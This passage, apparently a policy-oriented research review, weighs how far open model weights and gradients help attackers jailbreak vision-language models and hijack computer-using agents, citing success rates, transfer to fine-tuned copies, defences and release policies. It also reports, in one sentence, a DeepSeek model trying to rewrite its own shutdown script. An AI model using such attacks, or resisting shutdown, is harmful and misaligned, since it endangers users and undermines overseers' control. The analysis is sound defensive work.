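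Both methods had some advantage in this test. The requests came from a collection published with FigStep, and UltraBreak's image was optimised on other requests from the same collection.

Multimodal models therefore seem to follow the older image pattern when the attacker has the weights, and something closer to the text pattern when they don't.

### Hand-designed pictures on newer models

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026), Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues tested four ways of disguising a harmful request in pictures, none of which needs gradients. One is to write the request in a made-up picture code. As a control, they wrote the same requests in a similar code made of nonsense words and sent it as plain text. They also tested FigStep.

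The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of five attempts produced clear, usable harmful help, as judged by a vote of three AI models.

| Model | Picture code | Text code | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 10.7% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% | 89.3% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% | 86.8% | 49.1% |
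| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% | 84.9% | 11.3% |

The picture code averaged 56% and the text code 49%, and most of that difference came from Claude Haiku 4.5. On the other models, disguising the request seems to matter much more than whether the disguise is a picture. In the riddle attack, another of the four, the text version beat the picture version on all five models that received both.

Retrying, which takes no technical skill, also raised the success rate. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the picture code succeeded 15.1% of the time with one attempt and 40.9% with five.

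Azulay and colleagues warn that some attacks failed only because the model misread the picture, so better models may be easier to attack this way. But they found that a small filter on the model's answers caught most of the harmful ones. Such a filter should also work against optimised images, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got the answer.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, report how often models answered with no attack, which makes their results easier to interpret. They used technical pictures, such as diagrams and floor plans, that a model must understand to give the harmful answer. For their own attack, they trained a small model to plan a whole conversation around each picture.

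| Attack | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| FigStep | 0.6% | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Planned conversation | 13.8% | 46.3% | 43.8% |

UltraBreak had no clear effect on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, while FigStep nearly tripled the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies used different requests, so their success rates aren't comparable.

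In the planned conversation, Zhang, Ge and colleagues used gradients to train the planner, an open-weight model called Qwen3-VL-4B, rather than to alter a picture. Another open model of similar ability would probably have worked just as well, so withholding one new release wouldn't prevent the attack.

Some evidence suggests that gradients do give misusers more. *Jailbreak Connectivity* reported a 41.9% success rate on GPT-5.6 with optimised images, compared with 8.2% for the picture code on GPT-5.2. However, the models, requests and judges all differ, and it is unclear how much of the 41.9% was due to the images.

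No single ranking of attacks is likely to hold for every model. FigStep succeeded 45.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.8% on GPT-5.2. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran 13 gradient and hand-designed attacks through the same process on 18 open and closed models, and also found that models differ significantly in which kinds of attack they resist. A developer can use their toolbox to compare gradient and hand-designed attacks on its own model.

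### AI agents that devise attacks

Gradient attacks used to require someone who could write and tune the search program. AI agents can now do much of that work.

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents more than 30 published gradient attacks on text models and told them to develop better ones. The agents wrote a new search program, tested it, read the results and tried again. One target was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model that screens messages for other AI systems. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing attack got past it 48% of the time, compared with 80% for the best new attack.

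The 80% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers ran the agents twice, for 100 versions each time, and reported the version from each run that did best on those 40 requests. This selection favours lucky versions, although the best one from the other run still reached 75%.

The agents' methods also worked on a model they weren't developed on, Meta-SecAlign-70B, which is trained to ignore instructions that an attacker plants in its input. The best earlier gradient attack made the model print a chosen word 82% of the time, and the agents' best methods did so every time. But Nasr and colleagues had already attacked the same model successfully 96% of the time, on a different test, with a search that used no gradients.

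The agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas, and they did much worse without the library of published attacks. The researchers don't consider the results a "step change in jailbreak strength", and they note that the new attacks need the target model's weights.

Agents can improve gradient-free attacks in the same way. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks, keeping a change only if three AI judges give the results a better score. Agents therefore reduce the skill needed for both kinds of attack, and it isn't clear which kind they help more.

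### Cost and reuse

Researchers rarely report how much money or effort an attack takes. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the human effort. Most counted queries instead, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries but was the last to submit.

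A single gradient attack takes little computing. Each attack on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which takes about 12 minutes on a graphics card that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Developing the method takes far more time and skill. FigStep needs only software that can put words in a picture.

The best argument that gradients help misusers is that people can reuse the results. Cui and colleagues point out that FigStep needs a new picture for every request, whereas one optimised image can serve for many. A single expert could therefore publish an image that thousands of unskilled people copy. Let F be the time it takes to make the image, v the time for each use, p the success rate and n the total number of uses:

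> time per success = (F + n × v) / (n × p)

Suppose an expert spends 40 hours making an image that works half the time, and each use takes a minute. The work per success is then about eight hours if the image is used 10 times and about seven minutes if it is used 1,000 times.

Now suppose that a hand-designed picture works 40% of the time and takes five minutes per request. Each success takes 12.5 minutes on average, so the shared image saves time overall after about 460 uses. If a simple program cuts the five minutes to one, each success takes only 2.5 minutes, and the shared image saves time only after 9,600 uses. These figures are invented, but they show that reuse matters less when the alternative is easy to automate.

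Written jailbreaks can be reused too. Cui and colleagues note that researchers often collected early ones from online communities such as Reddit and Discord. When a copied prompt stops working, a misuser can also reword it, but they can't repair a copied optimised image without learning to make one.

A shared image also has to work on the model its users are targeting. If that model is open-weight, unskilled users can download an altered copy of the model instead of using the image. If it is closed, the image has to transfer to it, and the company can block the file after seeing it. Some images, like the one from *Seeing No Evil*, may not survive the compression that messaging services often apply.

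The reuse argument would be much stronger if someone published an image that worked reliably on a leading closed model for any request, even after compression. UltraBreak was an attempt at such an image, but it fell short on the larger closed models.

### What attackers have been seen to do

People who defend real systems told Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers guess and use simple tricks, while researchers study elaborate algorithms. Their paper takes its title from this complaint.

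Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then looked at about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's AI detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the criminals had used decades-old tricks.

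They explain this by saying that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Real products also have several layers of defence, so fooling one model is often not enough. They end their conference slides with "We cannot prove it (yet)", referring to whether real attackers compute gradients.

Lists of real-world attacks can also mislead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined alleged cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One problem it describes is that academics carried out some of the attacks on real products without malice. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not that a criminal would use it.

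The argument is still current in computer security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper about detecting network intrusions, repeats it and adds that real attackers can't get the gradients of a deployed model. That is a fair assumption for a company's private intrusion detector but false for a product that runs a published model unchanged.

The evidence of actual misuse depends on the method:

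- **Altered copies of open models.** Misuse is well documented, most clearly in the sexual abuse material that criminals make with altered image generators.
- **Written jailbreaks.** People share them openly online, so their use isn't in doubt, though a shared prompt doesn't show how much harm followed.
- **Adversarial images.** Apruzzese and colleagues found no case, but they searched before vision-language models came into wide use. Their result can't show whether criminals have used such images on these models since.

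Even a recent search that found nothing would be hard to interpret. Suppose each incident has a chance s of being recognised and made public. The chance that n incidents leave no public trace is:

> chance of no reported case = (1 − s)ⁿ

If s, the chance that an incident is reported, is 1%, there is about a 37% chance that a hundred incidents would all go unreported. We don't know s, but it may well be low, because the altered picture can look normal and the victim may blame an ordinary mistake by the model. Nobody but the attacker sees an attack on a private copy. The absence of cases would be stronger evidence if the operators of large hosted models, who can inspect the images that users send, reported finding none.

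Attackers' past behaviour may also be a poor guide to what they will do next, because the easiest method can change. If companies learn to stop written and hand-designed jailbreaks, attackers will have more reason to try gradients. GPT-5.2 already resists most of the hand-designed pictures in Azulay and colleagues' tests. But the output filters that stop hand-made jailbreaks would often stop gradient-optimised ones too.

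### Whose abilities gradients raise

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and the time they are willing to spend. It recommends that developers state their assumptions about these attributes before testing a model, much as medical researchers publish a plan before a trial.

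Any successful jailbreak can make up for an attacker's lack of subject knowledge, because the model supplies it. A gradient attack offers the same benefit but takes more technical skill to prepare, so it makes sense only for someone who has that skill, lacks the subject knowledge and can't get the answer more easily. The table applies this reasoning to four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Easiest method | What gradients add |
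|---|---|---|
| A novice who wants harmful help | An altered open model, or a copied prompt | Almost nothing, unless someone shares an image that works |
| A programmer who wants help from a stronger closed model | Repeated written or hand-designed jailbreaks | Another method to try if those fail |
| A well-funded group with experts | Fine-tuning a strong open model | A small addition to skills it already has |
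| A fraudster who wants to fool someone else's AI agent | An altered picture, if the agent acts on pictures | Possibly a great deal |

The programmer is the hardest case to judge. AI agents are making gradient attacks easier for such people, and a larger open model might produce images that transfer better. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* points out that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones, and cites an estimated lag of six months to a year. As that gap shrinks, the programmer has less reason to attack a closed model.

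The fraudster's position is different because fine-tuning a private copy doesn't change the victim's system, and an obvious trick may alert the victim. In Qian and Kang's shopping experiment, an altered photograph worked about twice as often as a hand-made pop-up, and its success rate doubled again when the attacker had the target model's weights.

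## What happens to systems that share the released weights?

A fraudster has the best chance of fooling someone else's AI agent when that agent runs on a model anyone can download. Publishing a model's weights most exposes the products that other companies build on those weights and the closed models that the developer sells alongside the open one.

Products built on released weights are clearly at risk. In the most direct test, an image prepared on a public model got privately fine-tuned versions of that model to start complying with 86.5% to 99.4% of harmful requests. There is much weaker evidence that closed models from the same family are at risk. Adversarial images have also made computer-controlling agents run harmful commands, but only when the agents used the same models that the attackers had used to prepare the images.

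### What a closer surrogate is worth

Neither the fine-tuning argument nor the public-encoder argument settles these cases. The attacker has to fool a product running someone else's copy of the model, which the attacker cannot fine-tune. A public encoder such as CLIP may be only loosely related to the encoder in that product, whereas the newly released model is the one the product was built from.

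The toy model with 150,528 pixel values shows why this matters. Suppose a company fine-tunes it, and a share p of its weights change sign while the rest stay the same. An image prepared on the original now pushes the wrong way on those pixels:

> shift on the fine-tuned model = (1 − 2p) × shift on the original

If 10% of the signs change, the image keeps 80% of its effect. It raises the probability of the attacker's chosen answer from 1% to about 31%, compared with 53% on the original. If half the signs differ, as they would in an unrelated model with random weights, the effect disappears.

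In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much having the target's base model helps a text attack. They made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight open chat models and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. The attacker had the original model but could not query the fine-tuned versions. Attacks usually transferred best from the model that the target was fine-tuned from.

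For example, the team ran Zou and colleagues' suffix search on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna. The suffixes succeeded 40.2% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6% to 21.8% on versions of the other seven models. The lowest rate was for Llama 2 13B, a larger model from the same family.

The team also designed an attack to survive fine-tuning:

| Attack | Average success on fine-tuned versions, lowest to highest of eight base models |
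|---|---|
| A copied hand-written jailbreak | 0% to 9% |
| Ordinary gradient search on the base model | 9% to 40% |
| Attack designed to survive fine-tuning | 63% to 89% |

This stronger attack depended less on having the right base model. Its success rate was often above 60% even when the team prepared it on an unrelated base model, so a new release would add less to an attacker's chances than the last row suggests.

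The main version of the attack reads the model's internal values but computes no gradients. A version that uses gradients did worse on the fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B, averaging 57% compared with 70% for the main version. So for text, the attacker needs the weights more than the gradients.

### Private versions of Qwen2-VL

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with images. They fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL on either 205,000 general questions about images or 3,927 examples of careful reasoning about safety. The attacker prepared a single image using the public model, added a text instruction to each of 520 harmful requests, and never queried the fine-tuned versions.

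The table shows success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model after training on the safety examples. The third column gives the rate for the best of four ordinary adversarial images.

| Parts that the team retrained | Text instruction alone | Ordinary image | Simulated Ensemble Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 2.3% | 70.8% | 93.1% |
| Language model and connector | 1.5% | 65.3% | 92.6% |
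| Language model and vision encoder | 1.9% | 0% | 89.2% |
| Everything | 1.9% | 0% | 86.5% |

Ordinary jailbreak images stopped working once the team retrained the vision encoder. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that jailbreak images transfer only between very closely related models. But a company that tested its product with ordinary jailbreak images alone would have thought it was safe, even though the stronger attack would still have worked almost every time.

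These success rates call for some caution because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer opened with a set phrase of agreement and contained no stock refusal. They did not check whether the rest of the answer was useful. The text instruction also pushed the model towards that opening, and without the instruction, the success rate on the fully retrained model fell from 86.5% to 17.7%.

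However, in a separate test without the instruction, the image still raised the share of toxic continuations from 15.1% to 58.2%, while ordinary images lowered it.

#### Does more fine-tuning help?

The team varied which parts of the model they retrained, but not how long they trained. Retraining the whole model on the general questions left the attack's success rate at 91.2%, slightly higher than after the safety training. The general set was about 50 times larger but gave no extra protection, although the model learned different things from the two datasets.

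Tan and colleagues also found that their text attack worked about as well when they changed the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Companies that train on millions of examples might get more protection, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small by comparison.

Fine-tuning can also make a product less safe before anyone attacks it. The original 7-billion-parameter model failed to refuse 0.4% of the harmful requests. After the team retrained just its language model on the general questions, that figure rose to 45.4%.

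#### Whom the attack would hurt

The fine-tuning argument already covers the main harm in this test. A misuser would gain something new from the attack only if the company had trained its version in dangerous skills or connected it to private data.

The results matter more as a sign that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses. If a jailbreak image can still work after full retraining, an image that changes how a model reads an invoice might too. Such an attack would hurt the company and its customers, and the attacker could not get the same result from a private copy of the model. But Wang and colleagues tested only jailbreaks and toxic text.

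### Closed models from the same developer

In *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) imagined an attacker who sends the same harmful request to several models and needs only one of them to answer. For each of four closed models, they chose an open model as a stand-in, trained an image generator to attack it, and then tried the generated images on the closed model.

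| Open stand-in | Closed target | Connection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen-VL-Max | Same developer | 51.2% |
| GLM-4V-9B | GLM-4V-Plus | Same developer | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same developer and related technology | 46.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | GPT-4o | None | 55.2% |

The three related pairs averaged 52.8%, slightly less than the unrelated pair. This doesn't show that a shared family is useless to an attacker, because some closed models may simply be easier to jailbreak than others. A fair comparison would try each stand-in's images on all four targets:

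> family effect = average success of matched pairs − average success of mismatched pairs

Xiang and colleagues tried random pairings and report that their chosen pairs worked better, so sharing a model family seems to have made the attacks more successful. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The comparison also has no baseline without an attack, and the closed models it used are old.

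For 86.8% of the requests, at least one of the four closed models complied. If the models had failed independently, the figure would have been about 95%, so they must tend to refuse the same requests. An attacker who can try all four models loses little if one developer withholds an open model.

Sharing weights may matter more than belonging to the same model family. Images that Wang and colleagues prepared on Qwen2-VL worked on heavily retrained copies of that model but transferred poorly to the next generation, Qwen2.5-VL. A developer therefore has more reason to worry if its closed model started from the same weights as its open one than if it trained the two separately.

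### Agents that run on open models

A misleading image can cause an agent that controls a computer to take a harmful action. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed adversarial images on web pages that agents visited during harmless tasks. They designed the images to make the agent run a command on the user's computer that would, for example, copy a private key, delete a folder or shut down a secure network connection.

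The team tested five open models in 120 cases each. The table shows the attack's path from the model's output, through the software that turns that output into actions, to the computer.

| Model | Produced the command | Software accepted it as the intended action | Computer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
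| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Testing only the models' output would have overstated the danger fourfold and ranked UI-TARS as the most vulnerable, although it was the only model that never did any damage. In some successful attacks, the agent ran the harmful command and then went back to the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

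Liu and colleagues prepared each image on the model it would attack. Their results therefore apply to companies that run released weights unchanged, and do not show whether the attacks work after fine-tuning. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, the program where users type commands. Moving an image could also make it fail. In one check, an image made the model produce the attacker's command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position on the page and in none of 96 attempts elsewhere.

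In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) made images that were more robust to changes around them. They hid the images in a desktop background or a social media post and tested agents running on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models. Images prepared across many tasks and screens triggered the harmful output 75% to 100% of the time on new tasks and screens. One image worked on all three models used to prepare it.

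That image failed on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, even though one of the three was its instruction-tuned version. Further training was apparently enough to break the attack, as it was for ordinary images on Qwen2-VL. Neither agent study tried an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, which is the most important missing experiment for companies that adapt open models into agents.

A shared model also lets one image reach many victims. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, an attack that succeeded one time in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers.

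Attackers can also hijack agents without gradients. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, got agents to click on hand-designed pop-ups 86% of the time on average. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help. A click does less damage than a command, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A person watching the screen would usually recognise such a pop-up, so gradients may mainly help attackers conceal the attack.

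### What developers and deployers can do

A developer can use different vision encoders in its open and closed models. The Qwen2-VL results suggest that lightly retraining the same encoder isn't enough, because the stronger attack still worked afterward. The poor transfer to Qwen2.5-VL suggests that a new design or separate pretraining would work better. The developer would have to pay to train a second encoder, and may have to give up using its best one in both models.

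Companies that build on the open model can use a hardened encoder, although the one in the shopping-agent study gave only limited protection. Downloading such an encoder is much cheaper than training one, but attackers can download it too and use it to prepare their images.

Further safety training takes few resources, but it works better against some attacks than others. Xiang and colleagues tested VLGuard, the training set from *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, against an image jailbreak on four open models. It cut the jailbreak's success rates from 39–78% to 12–23%. Safety training did little against attacks designed to survive fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' image attack still succeeded at least 86.5% of the time, and Tan and colleagues' text attack 47% to 75% of the time. Refusal training also doesn't protect a system that reads invoices, because the requests it receives are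 all legitimate.

Tan and colleagues propose a less obvious defence, in which the company secretly reorders and rescales the model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its answers. This cut the text attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%, with no noticeable loss of performance. Rosati and colleagues used a similar rescaling for the opposite purpose, to undermine data filtering.

The defence requires few resources, but it can't protect a company that runs the model without fine-tuning it, because the altered copy gives exactly the same answers as the original. An attacker can also guess the secret change. The best of ten random guesses reached a success rate of about 30%, and each guess took about 12 hours on a graphics card. The defence still needs testing on images and by independent researchers.

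Checking inputs is easier to add to an existing product. But mild image cleaning stops only some misreading attacks, and cleaning strong enough to stop more may change the picture's details. A filter for unnatural text had no effect on Tan and colleagues' attack. For agents, shifting each screenshot slightly might defeat images as fragile as those in *AgentHijack*. But an attacker who expected this could prepare an image that works in several positions, and the shift could make the agent's clicks less accurate.

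Checking actions looks more promising, because it doesn't depend on recognising the image. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate checker that compares the agent's next action with the user's request and doesn't take the screen as input. Liu and colleagues suggest extra confirmation before an agent changes system files or runs commands. Neither team tested its suggestion, but a similar check on prices was the best defence in the shopping-agent study, though it reduced accuracy somewhat. Asking the user to confirm every command would be safer still, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

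A developer that learns of a serious flaw can also warn the companies using its model, but it can't make them act. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that flaws in a few widely used base models can cause many products to fail together. In a hypothetical case where a warning reaches 60% of the affected companies, half of those act on it, and the fix stops 60% of attacks, the warning would prevent only 18% of the harm. Raising any of these three shares would prevent more, but a public warning also alerts attackers to the flaw.

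The developer would first need to know who uses the model. According to the framework, decentralised distribution makes this hard to track. Download counts are a poor guide to how many products share a base model, because one company may download the same files hundreds of times and a single download may end up in a product with a million users. A voluntary register of deployers would give the developer someone to contact, but it would require some paperwork and create a list that attackers would want.

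## What release policies and laws now ask developers to test

A developer could probably follow the main release policies and laws of 2026 and still publish a multimodal model without running any gradient attacks on images. The newest policies require testing the model without safeguards, but they focus much more on what it could help someone do, such as break into a network or make a weapon, than on what an attacker could do to products built on it.

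Release policies and laws can be compared on three points: whether the developer must test the model without its safeguards, whether it must run gradient attacks on the model's inputs, and whether it must count harm to other companies' models and products.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. The file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026). It is unclear whether the company withdrew the policy or only the document.

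Under the policy, DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately, so a model that it clears for its own website may still fail the test for download. It grades each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that people can use only through a controlled service. The tiers work like this:

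> L1 if s < o
>
> L2 if o ≤ s < f
>
> L3 if s ≥ f

Here s is the new model's ability in one risk area, o is that of the strongest open-weight model, and f is that of the leading controlled models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in practice DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits.

DeepSeek can publish an L1 model after its standard checks. An L2 model must meet extra conditions, which 程 (2026) lists in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its "red lines", the outcomes it treats as unacceptable. It must reduce the risks, preferably with measures that keep working after release, and consider releasing the model in stages. Its ethics committee must also approve. DeepSeek can't publish an L3 model's weights unless an internal record shows a safety margin between the remaining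 risk and the red lines. It has not promised to publish that analysis.

Because the tiers depend on what is already public, a model can fall into a lower tier without becoming any safer. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 on hacking and the best controlled model scores 70. A new model that scores 60 is L2. Once DeepSeek publishes it, the open baseline rises to 60, and a later model that scores 59 is only L1. Small increases in risk can therefore accumulate across releases. DeepSeek plans to record each release's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, but 程 does not report whether a high cumulative figure could move a model up a tier.

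#### What "without guardrails" covers

According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek retests every open-weight candidate with its server-side protections switched off. In an outside evaluation in November 2026, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reports. Downloaded copies run without those filters, so testing only the hosted version would have shown less than a third of their true rate.

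Switching off the filters leaves the model's refusal training in place. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by training the refusals away before testing. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention malicious fine-tuning or gradient attacks on inputs, but they are summaries, and the full document may include one or both.

DeepSeek's evaluators also assess whether a model is inclined to use a dangerous ability. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model that can deceive people is different from one that also tends to do so. This distinction helps in judging how a model will treat honest users. It is less useful for judging the risk from attackers, because fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies and an adversarial image can make a model act against them.

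In these accounts, other companies' models serve only as points of comparison. The tiers do not depend on whether a release would help someone attack those models, or on how many products will run on the new weights. A small vision-language model that is weak at hacking and biology would be L1 in all four areas, even if thousands of businesses adopted it and every attacker then had the exact weights those businesses use.

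The ethics committee could still raise the issue. It has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. However, only releases at L2 and above need its approval, so a model like this would not.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes closer to describing the risk to products that share released weights. It is voluntary guidance, and it asks developers to judge a release on four dimensions together:

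- The deployment environment is where and how people will run the model. A developer can't control this after an open release, so the same ability carries a higher chance of misuse.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm. The framework describes four kinds of user, from ordinary people who copy published jailbreaks to groups with a developer's resources. An open release reaches all of them at once.
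- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible, including after an attacker has fine-tuned it.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better computer security.

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. No formula sets this threshold, so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

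The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on hosting platforms and other companies to limit the damage.

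#### Changes to the model and changes to the input

The framework calls for tough worst-case tests in which testers fine-tune the model for harm, edit its weights and alter its internal activations. Testers should also check whether the model's safeguards survive pruning, compression, merging with other models and several other changes.

None of these tests uses an adversarial image, which changes only the input. The full-access audits that the framework calls for would let auditors run gradient attacks on images but would not require them to.

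Yet Concordia AI and Z.AI include "adversarial vulnerabilities" among the flaws that a few widely used base models can spread to many products.

However, they class this as an accident risk, while their worst-case tests are designed for misuse. An altered invoice fits neither category, because the attack is deliberate but the model gives no dangerous help. The framework has no test that measures this risk.

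The amount of testing also depends on how capable the model is. A model that is more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. Concordia AI and Z.AI chose this approach so that most open-weight developers would face no extra burden. It makes sense for biological weapons, where a weak model can do little harm, but less sense for altered images. If a cheap, less capable model runs in 5,000 products and a frontier model runs in 50, a flaw in the cheap model could affect a hundred times as many products.

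Concordia AI also wrote, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the general framework from which DeepSeek takes its red lines, and DeepSeek commissioned its November evaluation. If Concordia AI added attacks on inputs to its list of worst-case tests, at least two large Chinese developers would have a reason to adopt those tests.

### Other developers

Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The twelve included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no company from mainland China. Every policy in the first version of METR's comparison, from 2024, used capability thresholds, meaning that the developer takes extra precautions once a model can do something sufficiently dangerous. Misreading an altered picture is a weakness rather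 than a dangerous ability, so it would not normally put a model over a threshold.

In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI likewise tested for dangerous skills, and only in a text model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites Meta's current policy as evidence that developers acknowledge how poorly they can monitor open-weight models after release. That difficulty is a good reason to look for attacks before release.

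Chinese developers have recently focused on the risk of their models being used for hacking. Alibaba and Tencent announced steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, 观察者网 reports. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)).

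Data filtering of this kind does not help a business whose copy of the model misreads pictures. The omission matters more for Alibaba because researchers prepared many of the strongest image attacks on its Qwen models, and businesses build products on those models.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring developers to test their models with gradient attacks, but neither of its two relevant provisions fully covers an open-weight release.

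Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. A model published under an open licence is exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless it has systemic risk. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, outside evaluators should also have access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards.

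Gradient attacks and tricky prompts typed by a group of people are both forms of adversarial testing, and Article 55 does not specify which a developer must use. A regulator could reasonably expect gradient attacks on a model that takes images, but a developer could argue that it had complied without them.

The definition of systemic risk is more promising. It covers serious harms from highly capable models that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model's developer to the businesses that build on it and their customers. A flaw that thousands of products inherit from the same weights seems to fit, but a single company's loss to an altered invoice does not.

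Many popular open-weight models will never reach this level. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate for training is:

> operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The name Qwen4-35B-A3B suggests that the model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, an illustrative figure, training would have taken about 7 × 10²³ operations, or roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, and one factor it can consider is the number of business users, which is more relevant to the risk from altered images than computing power is.

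METR (2025) turned the code's safety chapter into a template that companies can adapt. One part covers how well safeguards work, and another covers whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The second part resembles DeepSeek's comparison with public models and has the same weakness, because two models can be equally poor at biology even if releasing only one of them would give attackers the exact weights of a popular product.

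#### Who answers for the finished product

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to take appropriate measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and those that judge whether a person should get credit.

So a company that sold a recruitment tool built on an open vision-language model would have to deal with altered photographs and CVs. The duty falls on the company, not on the developer who published the weights. The company may lack the skill to run gradient attacks, and it may not be able to repair a flaw it finds in the vision encoder. Software that reads invoices isn't on the list, so the firm in the invoice example would not have this duty.

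According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a business that modifies an open model takes on a developer's duties when its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Light fine-tuning to read invoices is unlikely to qualify. It is not settled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model to cause harm.

### China's signals

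Chinese policy on open weights is shifting, but no national rule seems to require gradient attacks before a release. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concluded that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models and might not continue. By July 2026, analysts were warning that regulation could soon change because open models such as GLM-5.2 were quickly catching up with the frontier (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

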